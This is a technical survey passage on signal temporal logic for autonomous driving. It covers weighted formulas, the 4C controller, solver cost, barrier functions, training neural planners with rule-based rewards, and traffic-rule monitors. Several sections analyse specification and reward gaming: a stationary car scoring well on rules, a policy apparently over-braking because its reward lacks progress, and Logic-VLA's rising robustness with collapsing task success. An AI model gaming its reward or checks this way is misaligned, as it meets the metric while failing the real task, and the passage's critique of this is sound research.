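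Engineers need to check how their software interprets weights. The Michigan group's learned weights are plain multipliers, but *STL and wSTL control synthesis* (Cardona, Kamale and Vasile, 2025) encodes the weighted robustness of Mehdipour and colleagues, which multiplies a satisfied part of an "and" by 1 − w. Under that definition, learned weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would become multipliers of 0.1 and 0.9, reversing the passenger's preference without making the drive unlawful. An engineer can detect this mistake by recomputing the finished drive's score with the definition used in learning and comparing it with the solver's value.

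### Computing time

Binary variables, which can only be 0 or 1, make the problem slow to solve. *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control* (2015) notes that the computation required grows exponentially with their number, which restricted real-time use to small systems. Kurtz and Lin (2022), in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*, encode "and" without binary variables and need only a logarithmic number for "or". An "eventually" over 100 steps then needs about 7 binary variables instead of 100.

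Driving formulas can need more of these variables than they appear to. "Always stay 2 metres from the pedestrian" contains no "or", but the area outside a circle can't be described by linear constraints that all hold at once. One solution is to draw a square around the circle. The car is outside if it is in front of the square, behind it, to its left or to its right, which introduces an "or" at every time step. A 12-second drive with ten steps per second then needs 480 variables, or 240 with a logarithmic encoding.

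*Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants* (2026) measured how computing time grows with problem size. A mixed-integer solver succeeded in all ten runs on the smallest test problem, taking 132 seconds on average. On the largest, it succeeded in only one of ten runs within 10,000 seconds. The paper's method ranks the possible ways to satisfy the formula's alternatives, then solves an ordinary optimization problem for each one it tries. It took 13 to 135 seconds, which is much faster but still too slow for a car that has to replan several times a second.

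Gradient-based optimization can be faster and can handle nonlinear motion directly. Mehdipour and colleagues used it to plan 20 steps for a simulated robot in about 1.2 seconds. The robot could visit either of two regions, and the plan sent it to the one with the larger weight. But a gradient method may stop at a drive that is better only than similar drives, and it may fail to find a lawful drive even when one exists.

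### The 4C method

Traffic rules leave out much of what makes driving look normal. Karagulle, Valdez Calderon and Ozay therefore combine learned weights with a demonstration in a method called 4C ("custom-and-correct-by-construction controller"). In their pedestrian-crossing scenario, the formula requires the car to keep at least 2 metres from the pedestrian, reach a goal region, and stay within the loose acceleration and jerk limits from the 2024 study.

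The method learns the weights through adaptive questions, then selects the recorded demonstration that scores highest under them. Finally, it uses PyTeLo to find the drive that minimizes

(distance to the demonstration) − λ × (weighted robustness),

subject to the equations of motion and the hard constraint that robustness be positive. The distance adds up the differences from the demonstration in position, speed and heading at every time step, each multiplied by a fixed factor. The number λ determines how much the learned preferences count relative to similarity. Two invented lawful drives illustrate its effect, where the lower objective wins.

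| Drive | Distance to demonstration | Weighted robustness | Objective, λ = 1 | Objective, λ = 100 | Objective, λ = 100, outermost weights halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1.0 | 39 | −60 | −10 |
| B | 90 | 1.8 | 88.2 | −90 | 0 |

With λ = 1, the optimizer chooses drive A, which resembles the demonstration, but with λ = 100 it chooses B. Halving the outermost weights doesn't change how the passenger ranks the drives, but it halves the scores, so the optimizer chooses A again. The same λ can therefore have different effects for two passengers whose weights differ only in scale. Dividing each passenger's scores by the score of their best demonstration would make the values easier to compare.

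The group tested several values of λ on a demonstration that followed the rules. It used three weight valuations: all weights equal to 1, weights learned from a simulated person, and weights learned after reversing all of that person's answers. With λ = 0, all three gave the same drive, close to the demonstration. With λ = 100 and λ = 1,000, the drives moved further from it and differed more from each other. In the demonstration, the car stopped before reaching the pedestrian, but in one drive produced with the reversed weights, it crossed before the pedestrian arrived.

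Without the demonstration, the cars slowed down or steered towards the edge of the lane to increase their distance from the pedestrian. The formula rewards this distance but includes no clause about staying near the centre of the lane. The questionnaire couldn't correct this omission because its drives came from professional drivers, so participants had little opportunity to reject such behaviour. An optimizer searches through far more drives than anyone has compared, and it can exploit whatever the formula leaves out. An engineer could add a lane-centre clause but would have to anticipate every other omission too, whereas a demonstration supplies many of the missing driving habits at once.

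In another test, the demonstration broke the rule by coming within 2 metres of the pedestrian. With λ = 1,000, the method produced lawful drives under all three weight valuations. The hard constraint guarantees that the planned drive is lawful at any λ. With a small λ, however, the planned drive would tend to stay as close to the unlawful demonstration as the constraint allows, leaving little more than 2 metres between the car and the pedestrian.

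### A pilot with four people

Four people then tried the method on a simulator with a monitor, a steering wheel and pedals. They recorded several drives, discarded any they disliked, and answered up to 20 adaptively chosen comparison questions. For each person, the method produced one drive with λ = 100 and another with λ = 1. Participants compared the λ = 100 drive with the λ = 1 drive and with their own best demonstration, without knowing which was which.

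Three of the four participants preferred the λ = 100 drive to the λ = 1 drive, which they found unnatural. Three of the four also preferred their own demonstration to the λ = 100 drive because it seemed smoother. If four people chose at random, at least three would favour a given option 31 percent of the time, so neither result is strong evidence about people's preferences. The researchers intended the pilot mainly to collect feedback for later studies.

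The λ = 1 drive was unpopular, although it should have been close to a demonstration that the participant had chosen to keep, since λ = 1 gives the learned preferences little influence. If it looked unnatural, the problem probably arose when the planner and the simulated car reproduced the demonstration. The group suggests the same explanation for the complaints about smoothness. A fairer test would pass the demonstration through the same planner with λ = 0 and compare the result with the λ = 100 drive. Both drives would then have the same technical flaws, so a difference in preference would be better evidence about the learned weights.

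### The planned drive and the actual drive

The planner doesn't match the car because it requires linear equations, while a car's motion is nonlinear. For example, how far a car moves sideways depends on its speed multiplied by the sine of its heading. The planner therefore uses a linear approximation that is accurate only near one state, chosen based on how the demonstration begins.

The group's example uses a reference speed of 0.5 metres per second. In its equations, a car heading 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to one side moves 5 millimetres sideways in a tenth of a second, whatever its speed. A real car travelling at 10 metres per second would move about 10 centimetres, twenty times as far. A reference speed of 10 metres per second corrects this at first, but if the car then stops at the same angle, it continues to slide sideways in the plan at 1 metre per second. An optimizer that favours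 distance from a pedestrian could exploit this impossible movement. The printed equations also make a coasting car gain 0.5 metres per second at every step, probably because they omit a subtraction.

In the pilot, a separate controller drove the simulated car along the planned path. The car couldn't follow it exactly, and the corrections made its motion jerkier. The proof of lawfulness covers only the plan. If the plan passes 2.1 metres from a pedestrian and the car strays by 0.3 metres, the actual distance can fall to 1.8 metres, which violates the formula.

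A safety margin can compensate for such errors. Mehdipour and colleagues require the weighted robustness to exceed a threshold ε instead of zero, but the resulting margin in metres depends on the passenger's preferences. With ε = 0.3, a weight of 0.2 on the distance clause requires 1.5 metres beyond the legal minimum, while a weight of 3 requires only 0.1 metres. It would be safer to apply the threshold to the unweighted distance and require at least 2.3 metres for every passenger. This covers tracking errors of up to 0.3 metres, provided that the engineer has established that errors stay within that limit, but it does not cover violations between time steps.

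### Whether the ranking still needs to be safe

The hard constraint brings back the earlier objection that an engineer could use the plain formula to exclude unlawful drives and let an ordinary preference learner rank the rest. 4C shows that the constraint is enough to keep the plan lawful. When the demonstration is unlawful, the plan still follows the rules, even though the distance part of the objective gives the demonstration a perfect value of zero.

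The objection is correct about lawfulness. The alternative learner could also represent preferences that the weighted formula can't, such as stopping closer to the line. The weighted formula is still a practical objective because it fits into the same optimization problem as the constraint. A learner that uses the strengths of different frequencies in a signal would need a more complicated encoding, but a preference model that adds up linear features, such as average speed, would be just as easy to use.

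The weighted formula also helps keep drives away from the limit of the law, because weighted robustness rewards larger margins. If a passenger likes to pass close to pedestrians, an ordinary learner may give its highest score to an unlawful drive. The constrained optimizer then tends to choose a drive that only just obeys the rule, and a small tracking error is enough to break it. A fixed safety margin would give much of the same protection with any learner, so the weighted formula is mainly a convenience once the controller enforces the rules correctly. A safe ranking matters more when a system selects drives by score alone.

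### When the solver finds no lawful drive

Suppose a pedestrian steps onto the road 6 metres in front of a car travelling at 10 metres per second. Braking at 10 metres per second squared, the maximum 4C allows, the car stops after 5 metres, 1 metre from the pedestrian. If it can't steer around them, every possible drive breaks the 2-metre rule. The solver then finds the problem infeasible and returns no drive, even though the car urgently needs to brake.

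Removing the hard constraint would produce a drive, but the learned weights shouldn't be relied on to choose which rule to break, because they can rank a collision above an abrupt stop. PyTeLo has an extension that satisfies as much of an infeasible formula as possible. In Cardona and colleagues' example, a robot that has to be in two places at once goes to one of them. In driving, the part left unsatisfied must not be the pedestrian's safety, so when no drive satisfies the whole formula, the car should switch to minimum-violation planning with a fixed order of priorities.

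Some problems are infeasible only because the hard constraint in 4C covers the whole formula, including the goal and the comfort limits. It rules out a drive that avoids the pedestrian but doesn't reach the goal, just as it rules out a collision. Applying the constraint only to the traffic rules would allow more drives, and the objective could still reward comfort and progress.

Moving road users also make planning harder, because 4C plans a whole drive in advance and needs the pedestrian's position at every step. The drive that crosses before the pedestrian arrives is safe only if the pedestrian keeps to the expected timing. If the pedestrian starts to run, the plan may lead to a collision even though its calculated robustness was positive.

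The car can plan for several of the pedestrian's possible movements at once and require a safe distance in all of them, but this makes it more likely that no feasible plan exists. It can also replan as the pedestrian moves. Each new plan must then account for what the car has already done, or a car that has completed its stop at a stop sign will have to stop again. Even if a lawful plan exists now, there may not be one at the next update, so the car also needs an emergency manoeuvre.

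Faster solvers would make replanning more practical. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes mixed-integer programming as still the dominant approach, but uses solvers designed for logical conditions instead. It reports gains in efficiency and replanning for systems that move between discrete states. A car steers and brakes continuously, so its motion would first have to be approximated by such a system.

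### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function enforces a safety limit one step at a time, without planning the whole drive. It assigns each state of the car a number h that is zero or more when the state is safe. For the pedestrian rule, h could be the distance minus 2 metres. At each step, the controller chooses an input that satisfies

h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current step),

where γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. If h starts positive and the controller can always meet this condition, h never becomes negative.

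The value of γ determines how quickly the car may use up its margin. If the margin starts at 10 metres, at least 3.5 metres must remain after ten steps when γ = 0.1, but only 0.3 metres when γ = 0.3. A smaller γ therefore makes the car brake earlier. A passenger's choices could determine γ without changing the 2-metre rule. Cosner and colleagues have combined preference learning with control barrier functions, and Karagulle and colleagues list this work among earlier approaches to safe preference learning.

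The condition is useful only if the car can brake hard enough to satisfy it. If h is distance alone, a fast car could have a positive margin and still be unable to stop in time. The engineer can subtract the braking distance from h, so that a state counts as safe only if the car can still stop.

A barrier function is enough when the rules set limits that apply at every moment, such as a minimum distance or a speed limit, and the passenger's preferences mostly concern how early the car reacts. A stop sign is harder because the car must stop before it crosses. The controller could keep the car behind the stop line until a timer has recorded a one-second stop, but the engineer has to add the timer separately. With a weighted formula, the engineer can write the required order directly and compare whole drives, so it suits rules about sequences of events and preferences about the complete manoeuvre.

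The two methods can also work together, with the weighted formula producing the intended drive and a barrier function changing the controls when the pedestrian moves unexpectedly. Such a change may cause the car to miss the planned stop or goal, so the planner must then recompute the rest of the drive.

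## Training and scoring neural driving planners with formulas

The controllers described so far compute a drive from equations of motion and a formula. Many newer systems instead use a neural network that turns camera images directly into a planned path or into steering and throttle commands. Engineers usually first train the network to imitate recorded drives, then train it further to correct what imitation misses. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this further training post-training.

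A traffic-rule formula can guide this second stage, or it can rank several paths that the trained network proposes. A positive score still means that a drive is lawful. Training can make violations rarer, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will produce a drive with a positive score.

### A formal checker in place of the human judge

Pairwise comparisons need a judge, and the judge can be a program. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, used one to train Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to write driving instructions:

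1. The model writes several sets of steps for a task such as "turn right at the traffic light".
2. It rewrites the steps with a fixed list of conditions, such as "car from left", and four actions: stop, go straight, turn left and turn right.
3. A program converts the steps into a controller with a finite number of states.
4. A model checker, a program that examines every possible sequence of events, tests the controller in a hand-built model of the intersection against 15 rules in linear temporal logic.
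5. Of two answers to the same task, the one that satisfies more rules becomes the preferred one.

The checker finds errors that people easily miss. In one early answer, the controller checked for traffic from the left, then for pedestrians, and then turned right. If the light turned red and a car appeared from the left during the pedestrian check, the controller still turned.

About 3,000 pairs then went into direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without first fitting a separate score. The loss for one pair is

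−log σ(β × [log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))]),

where y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before this training, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with β × log(π/π_ref) as the score.

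Suppose β is 1 and the frozen copy gives both answers a probability of 0.2. The loss starts at log 2 ≈ 0.69. If training raises the preferred answer to 0.4 and lowers the other to 0.1, the difference in brackets is log 4 and the loss falls to about 0.22. But the loss falls by the same amount if the two probabilities drop to 0.1 and 0.025. The model then produces the preferred answer less often than before, and the lost probability has gone to answers that nobody compared.

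After training, the controllers satisfied more than 90 percent of the rules, up from 60 percent. This figure weights all rules equally, so an answer that breaks only the pedestrian rule scores higher than one that breaks two minor rules. The checker also reports only whether each rule was satisfied, not by how much.

A car can also score well on the rules while driving badly. One that stops and never moves again satisfies 12 of the 15, or 80 percent, which is better than the original model's average, because only three rules require the car to move at some point, for example after the light turns green. The stop-sign rule, □(stop sign ⇒ ◇stop), only requires the car to stop eventually, so a car can roll past the sign, stop at the next traffic light and still satisfy it.

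Yang and colleagues prove that a controller verified in the model also satisfies the rules in the real system, provided that the model includes every change the real system allows. Someone has to build that model by hand, and the guarantee no longer holds if they omit an event. The proof also covers only the controller that the checker has examined, so each new answer from the language model needs its own check.

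The later *LAD-VF* (2025) keeps the checker but uses it to revise the prompts instead of the model's parameters. Its loss is the share of rules violated, so violating 3 of 15 rules gives a loss of 0.2.

For networks that plan paths from camera images, a simulator's score usually replaces the logical verdict. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, build pairs from a score used by the driving benchmark NAVSIM:

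no collision × stays on the drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12.

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, so a collision, which sets the first factor to 0, makes the whole score 0 however comfortable the drive is. The preferred path has a high score and resembles the recorded human drive. The rejected path resembles either the human drive or the preferred path but has a low safety score. These pairs teach the network about small deviations that look human but are dangerous, such as drifting out of the lane while overtaking. The planner scored 90.0 out of 100, compared with 94.8 for the human drives.

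In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) label individual paths as desirable or undesirable instead of using pairs. They add the logarithms of similar factors, so a near-zero safety score outweighs good comfort. Safety doesn't have strict priority, however, because the factors are the network's own predictions and can take intermediate values. With equal weights, a path with a no-collision score of 0.5 and a progress-and-comfort score of 0.8 ties with one that scores 1 and 0.4.

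### Rule compliance as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each one and becomes more likely to repeat those with high rewards. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, derive this reward from the UK Highway Code. Their vision-language-action model, a network with 2 billion parameters that receives images and text and outputs control commands, first learned to imitate an automated driver on about 20,000 images from the simulator CARLA.

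They then turned three provisions of the code into logical checks. The car must adapt its speed to conditions, keep a safe following distance, and slow down for pedestrians and cyclists who have priority. A second, frozen network detects facts about the scene, such as "wet road" or "pedestrian crossing". For each image, the driving model proposes four actions, and a simple motion model predicts where each would take the car. An action scores +1 for each applicable rule it satisfies and −1 for each one it doesn't. Its reward is the average of these scores, plus 0.05 times the share of rules satisfied, minus the squared difference from the automated driver's action.

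If two rules apply, an action earns 1.05 for satisfying both, 0.025 for satisfying one and −1 for satisfying neither, before the imitation penalty. The update compares each action's reward with the average of its group. If four actions earn 1.05, 1.05, 0.025 and −1, the average is 0.28, so the first two become more likely and the others less likely. The reward penalizes ignoring a pedestrian and following too closely equally, unlike the rank-preserving rewards designed for rules with different priorities.

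The best of three training variants lowered the overall violation rate from 7.07 to 2.41 percent on about 3,600 test images. The average scores for each rule translate into these violation rates, counted only over images where the rule applied:

| Rule | After imitation only | After rule rewards, best variant |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 4.0% | 0% |
| Safe following distance | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| Priority of other road users | 100% | 0% |

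With imitation alone, the model never learned to slow down for people with priority, and on icy roads it met the speed rule only 43.6 percent of the time. Dagda and colleagues attribute the low rate to demonstrations that broke the rule. Rewards corrected both failures. Following distance hardly improved, perhaps because it depends on what the car ahead does next.

Dagda and colleagues also retrained the best variant with one rule missing from the reward each time.

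| Rule missing from the reward | Priority violations | Speed violations | Distance violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| priority | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| following distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

Violations of the priority rule rose from 0.0 to 6.1 percent when its reward was removed. The paper takes this as evidence that each reward mainly teaches the behaviour it describes. But they rose almost as much when the speed reward was removed, so much of the increase may have little to do with the priority reward. Slowing down helps with all three rules, so removing any one of their rewards weakens the incentive to brake. The evidence is clearer for following distance, whose violations increased only when its own reward was removed.

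The percentages in this second table are probably shares of all test images, because the distance rule's violation rate is 5.9 percent here, while its average score implies a rate of 10.1 percent among the images where it applied. If so, 6.1 percent of all images could be a large share of those in which the car had to give way.

### How reward gaming would show

The reward in this study has no term for reaching the destination, so the easiest way to earn it is to drive slowly. On straight roads, the best variant braked in 38.7 percent of cases, against about 30 percent for the other two variants, and accelerated in 4 percent, against about 10 percent. The rules require some of this extra braking, but the rest may be excessive. Excessive braking would show up in complete drives as long trip times or stops on empty roads, but the tests judged only predictions from recorded images.

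The same checks produced both the reward and the test results. If the scene-reading network misses a pedestrian, the priority rule doesn't apply, and the driving model receives no penalty in training or testing. Human labels for the test scenes would expose such errors.

Other driving rewards also have gaps. A common score compares a planned path with paths that people have rated, but only at 3 and 5 seconds. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds checks at 1, 2 and 4 seconds during training, because the path can drift anywhere between the two scored moments. To prevent excessive caution, *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the penalty for an unnecessary stop as large as the reward for a correct one.

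Robustness could instead serve as the reward, but one drawback is that it depends on the whole drive. A car that has just passed a stop sign may have the same position and speed whether or not it stopped, so a network given only the current state can't predict the reward. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) handles this for simulated robots by splitting a formula into timed subgoals and recording which ones the robot has reached.

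Second, averages can hide violations. Suppose one network satisfies the formula in half its drives with a margin of 10 and violates it in the other half by 1. Its average robustness is 4.5, while a network that always satisfies the formula with a margin of 1 averages only 1. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) therefore reward the probability of satisfying the formula. Their method tracks progress through the formula, and they prove that a network with the highest possible expected reward satisfies the formula with probability 1, though training isn't guaranteed to reach that maximum.

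### Learned rules that score candidate plans

Engineers can also use a formula to choose among a planner's proposals without changing the planner. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learns such a formula from human driving. The engineers supply 63 conditions, such as "approaching a stop sign", and 20 tests of the plan, such as "the car stays on the drivable area". A network with adjustable switches then learns the numerical thresholds, whether each condition or test should hold always or eventually, whether to negate it, and whether to join it to others by "and" or "or".

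The training data contain only good drives, so a formula that accepts every drive, such as "the car is in its lane or it isn't", fits them perfectly. Xiong and colleagues counter this by gradually tightening the thresholds and favouring "and" over "or". In tests on car-following scenarios, every learned rule was trivial when either measure was switched off, and none was trivial when both were on at the strengths they chose. An engineer can detect trivial rules by scoring a few deliberately bad drives.

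The learned rules include "always stay on the drivable area" and "if the car exceeds the speed limit, it must overtake at some point". The second rule permits speeding during an overtake, which the law in most places does not. Recorded drivers do this, so the method counts it as correct. In scenarios with few overtakes, the rule sometimes became a plain speed limit, so the exception depends on which drives are in the data. With enough recordings of rolling stops, the same method could learn a rule that permits them.

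In the closed-loop tests, where each chosen plan affects what happens next, a separate program proposed 15 paths at a time. The scores range from 0 to 1 and combine safety, rule compliance, progress and comfort.

| How the system picks a path | Other cars follow recordings | Other cars react |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Neural network | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| FLoRA | 0.92 | 0.93 |

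A lead of 0.02 over the hand-written rules is small, but those rules are hard to beat because the function behind them closely resembles the benchmark's metric, as *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) notes. Near pedestrians and cyclists, FLoRA scored 0.93 against 0.87 when other road users followed recordings, but 0.87 against 0.89 when they reacted.

The scorer also received the other cars' movements for the next four seconds, which a real car can only predict. The benchmark combines many criteria, so a score of 0.92 doesn't show how often the car broke a rule.

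The chosen path can be no better than the best one proposed. If every proposed path breaks a rule, the highest-scoring one does too. With recorded traffic, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.81 when there were only 3 paths to choose from.

FLoRA's rules are readable, but its switches are not fully on or off during training. Suppose a switch is 70 percent "and" and 30 percent "or", and its two inputs are −0.2 and 0.8. The blended value is 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.1, which is positive although the "and" fails. To extract a readable rule, Xiong and colleagues keep only the option with the larger weight. A planner that scores paths with the blended version can accept a path that the readable rule rejects, so it should use the extracted rule.

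### Logic-VLA

The methods above build one fixed set of rules into a system. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the network an STL formula as an input, together with camera images and a task in plain language, so the user can change the requirement without retraining. A separate encoder represents the formula as a graph of its operators and thresholds. With this graph, the model satisfied 82.0 percent of formulas from the training set, compared with 66.5 percent when the formula was added to the text.

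Training starts with 8,886 runs that satisfy their formulas, then uses 13,494 pairs of similar runs in which one satisfies the formula and the other violates it. The second stage uses a method related to DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two runs rather than continually widening it. It also adds a penalty whenever the model gets worse at reproducing the run that satisfies the formula, which addresses the weakness in the DPO example above.

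The tests don't include driving. A simulated quadcopter flew through warehouses, and the formulas limited only its position.

| Formulas | Satisfied before | Satisfied after | Task completed before | Task completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 41.3% | 82.0% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| New thresholds and times | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% | 92.2% |
| New structure | 56.8% | 82.0% | 89.3% | 87.5% |

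Between 18 and 25 percent of the flights still violated the formula, far too many for traffic rules.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version to maximize a smoothed robustness directly, and its results show the problem with averages. With the stronger of two settings, its mean robustness on training formulas was 2.33, against 0.81 for Logic-VLA, but it satisfied fewer formulas (78.8 percent) and completed only 45.0 percent of its tasks. A rising robustness score combined with falling task success is a clear sign of reward gaming.

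### Comparison with the weighted formula

| Method | Source of the preferences | Violations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with a model checker | engineers who wrote the 15 rules | under 10% of the rules |
| Highway Code rewards | engineers' reading of the code, and an automated driver | 2.41% overall |
| FLoRA | many recorded drivers, pooled | no separate figure |
| Logic-VLA | whoever writes the formula | 18–25% of flights |
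| Weighted formula with a hard constraint | the passenger, within the engineers' rules | none in the plan; tracking errors can cause some |

Only the last method learns an individual's taste. Logic-VLA could accept a personal requirement, but the person would have to state it as a formula. Other neural driving methods also account for personal taste. The survey by Yang and colleagues lists Drive My Way, which adapts a driving model to individual habits and spoken wishes. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* lets passengers ask for fast driving, comfortable driving or an emergency stop.

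*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes the closest equivalent to adjustable formula weights. Its system trains one network under many random weightings of safety, rule compliance, progress and comfort, and gives the network the current weights as an input. The developers then fix the weights at a single "careful-driver" setting. A passenger's choices could set them instead, but a large enough weight on progress could then make running a red light worthwhile. In the formula of Karagulle and colleagues, no weights can make running a red light rank above obeying it.

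Neural methods have a clear advantage in scale. FLoRA learned 124 rules from more than 100 hours of driving in four cities, and the Highway Code model works directly from camera images. The weighted formula has been tested in small studies of one scenario at a time, with positions and speeds already known. It is easier to inspect, though, because it has only a few clauses. Reviewing 124 learned rules is hard, and engineers can learn almost nothing from a network's parameters about why it braked.

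The two approaches fit together most naturally at the stage where FLoRA works, after a network has proposed several paths. The plain formula removes the paths that violate it, and the passenger's weights rank the rest. This avoids a slow search for a drive, and the chosen path is lawful if the car has correctly perceived the scene and predicted other road users' movements. If the formula removes every path, the car needs the fixed priorities between rules. None of these studies has tested this combination with passengers, so it is unknown whether a network's proposals would differ enough for personal weights to matter.

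## Checking that a drive keeps the rules

A car can break the rules even when its plan follows them, because the car may stray from the plan or a pedestrian may move unexpectedly. A neural planner may also choose a path that nobody has verified. Engineers therefore have to check what the car actually does. They use a monitor, which is a program that evaluates a specification on a drive, either from a recording or while the car is running.

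The monitor should use the formula without the passenger's weights. Positive weights can't turn a violation into a pass, but they distort the margin. With a weight of 0.2 on the distance clause, a car that comes 0.8 metres too close scores −0.16, which is no longer a distance in metres.

### Checking a recorded drive

Once a drive is over, the monitor has the whole signal and the check is simple:

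1. Record every quantity that the rules mention, such as distance and speed, with the time of each measurement.
2. Evaluate each rule separately with the unweighted formula.
3. Report whether the drive passed the rule, failed it, or never met the conditions under which it applies.
4. For each applicable rule, report the lowest margin and the moment at which it occurred.

A drive that encounters no pedestrians formally satisfies every rule about pedestrians. The "never applied" verdict prevents the common mistake of counting such drives as passes.

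This example uses three invented drives and two rules. The car must stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian and drive no faster than 13 metres per second. In drives 1 and 2, the car brakes for a pedestrian straight ahead. In drive 3, it passes a pedestrian at the roadside. The table gives the car's distance from the pedestrian and its speed, with the car treated as a single point.

| Time | Drive 1 | Drive 2 | Drive 3 |
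|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 11.0 m, 8 m/s | 9.2 m, 8 m/s | 7.6 m, 10 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m, 6 m/s | 5.7 m, 6 m/s | 2.9 m, 10 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 5.0 m, 4 m/s | 3.2 m, 4 m/s | 2.9 m, 10 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 3.5 m, 2 m/s | 1.7 m, 2 m/s | 7.6 m, 10 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 3.0 m, 0 m/s | 1.2 m, 0 m/s | 12.6 m, 10 m/s |

The distance margin is the distance minus 2, and the speed margin is 13 minus the speed. The monitor reports:

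| Drive | Distance rule | Lowest distance margin | Speed rule | Lowest speed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 1.0 m at 2.0 s | pass | 5 m/s at 0 s |
| 2 | fail | −0.8 m at 2.0 s | pass | 5 m/s at 0 s |
| 3 | pass | 0.9 m at 0.5 s and 1.0 s | pass | 3 m/s throughout |

Drive 2 first fails at 1.5 seconds and is at its worst at 2.0 seconds. An engineer looking for the cause should start with the moments before the first failure, when the car could still have braked harder.

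### Violations between samples

Drive 3 passes at every sample but breaks the distance rule between two of them. The pedestrian stands 1.5 metres from the car's path, and the car draws level with them at 0.75 seconds, halfway between two samples. At that moment the margin is −0.5 metres. The car is within 2 metres of the pedestrian for about a quarter of a second. With ten samples per second, the monitor would have measured a distance of about 1.6 metres and reported the violation.

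More frequent sampling makes such misses rarer, but a bound based on speed can rule them out. Every moment is within half a sampling interval of a sample. If the car and pedestrian approach each other at no more than 10 metres per second and the samples are 0.5 seconds apart, the true distance can be at most 2.5 metres less than the distance at the nearest sample. The drive is then certain to pass only if the distance is at least 4.5 metres at every sample. Drive 3 doesn't meet this condition, so the correct verdict from these samples is "undecided". With ten samples per second, the distance needed at every sample would fall to 2.5 metres.

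Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic*, address the problem during planning, when equations of motion describe the vehicle at every moment. They point out that sampling can also cause the opposite error. Under an "eventually" rule, the required event may happen between two samples, so checking only the samples can reject a drive that satisfies the rule.

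Earlier planners had already solved the problem for "always" rules by adding a running total to the equations of motion. The total grows while the vehicle violates the rule, for example by the square of the missing distance, and the planner requires it to be zero at the end. In drive 3, the total would reach about 0.034, although every sample passes. Uzun and Açıkmeşe extend the idea to "eventually" and "until" by replacing sums and products over time steps with integrals. A smoothing parameter controls how accurate the result is. They tested the method on a simple moving mass and a simulated quadrotor, but not on a car. The method depends on the equations of motion, so it can show that a plan keeps the rules between samples, but not that a real car followed the plan.

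Their definition of "until" differs slightly from the one that Karagulle and colleagues use. Theirs is inclusive, requiring the first condition to hold up to and including the moment when the second becomes true, while the Karagulle definition is exclusive and leaves out that moment. The earlier example, in which a car waits for a pedestrian to clear a crosswalk, scores 1 under the inclusive definition and 2 under the exclusive one. If the car enters the crosswalk at exactly the sample where the pedestrian is first clear, it fails under the inclusive definition and passes under the exclusive one. The learner, the planner and the monitor should therefore all use the same definition.

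### Running drives and predictions

While the car is still moving, the monitor has only part of the signal. It can report a violation of "always stay 2 metres away" as soon as one occurs, but it can't report a pass until the drive ends. For "eventually stop", it can report a pass as soon as the car stops, but it can't report a failure until the time allowed runs out. At 1.0 seconds in drive 2, the lowest distance margin so far is 1.2 metres. The final margin can be lower but not higher, so the monitor can only report that no violation has occurred yet.

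Reporting a violation when it happens is too late to prevent it, so a predictive monitor estimates what will happen next. In drive 2, the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared. To stop 2 metres from the pedestrian, it would have needed to brake at 4.4 from the start, at 4.9 from 0.5 seconds, or at 6.7 from 1.0 seconds. By 1.5 seconds, the violation has already occurred. An earlier warning allows gentler braking, but it relies more on assumptions about what the pedestrian and the car will do. The warning is a false alarm if, for example, the pedestrian is about to step back onto the pavement.

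*Confidence‐driven weighted retraining for predicting safety‐critical failures in autonomous driving systems* describes predictive monitors that give the driving system's inputs an "unexpectedness score" instead of evaluating traffic rules. A high score means the system is facing conditions it may not support, and the system can then switch to a safe state. Such a monitor could warn of trouble that no rule covers, but it can't determine whether a drive was lawful, because a car can break a rule in familiar conditions.

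### A monitor tested on Chinese traffic

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, built a monitor for Chinese traffic law and ran it on recordings of human drivers. They divided the 25 articles on motor vehicle behaviour into 93 separate rules and chose six representative articles for the tests. Each rule has a trigger that determines when it applies and a condition that the car must then meet. For example, the rule about driving on a lane line applies when the car's outline overlaps the line.

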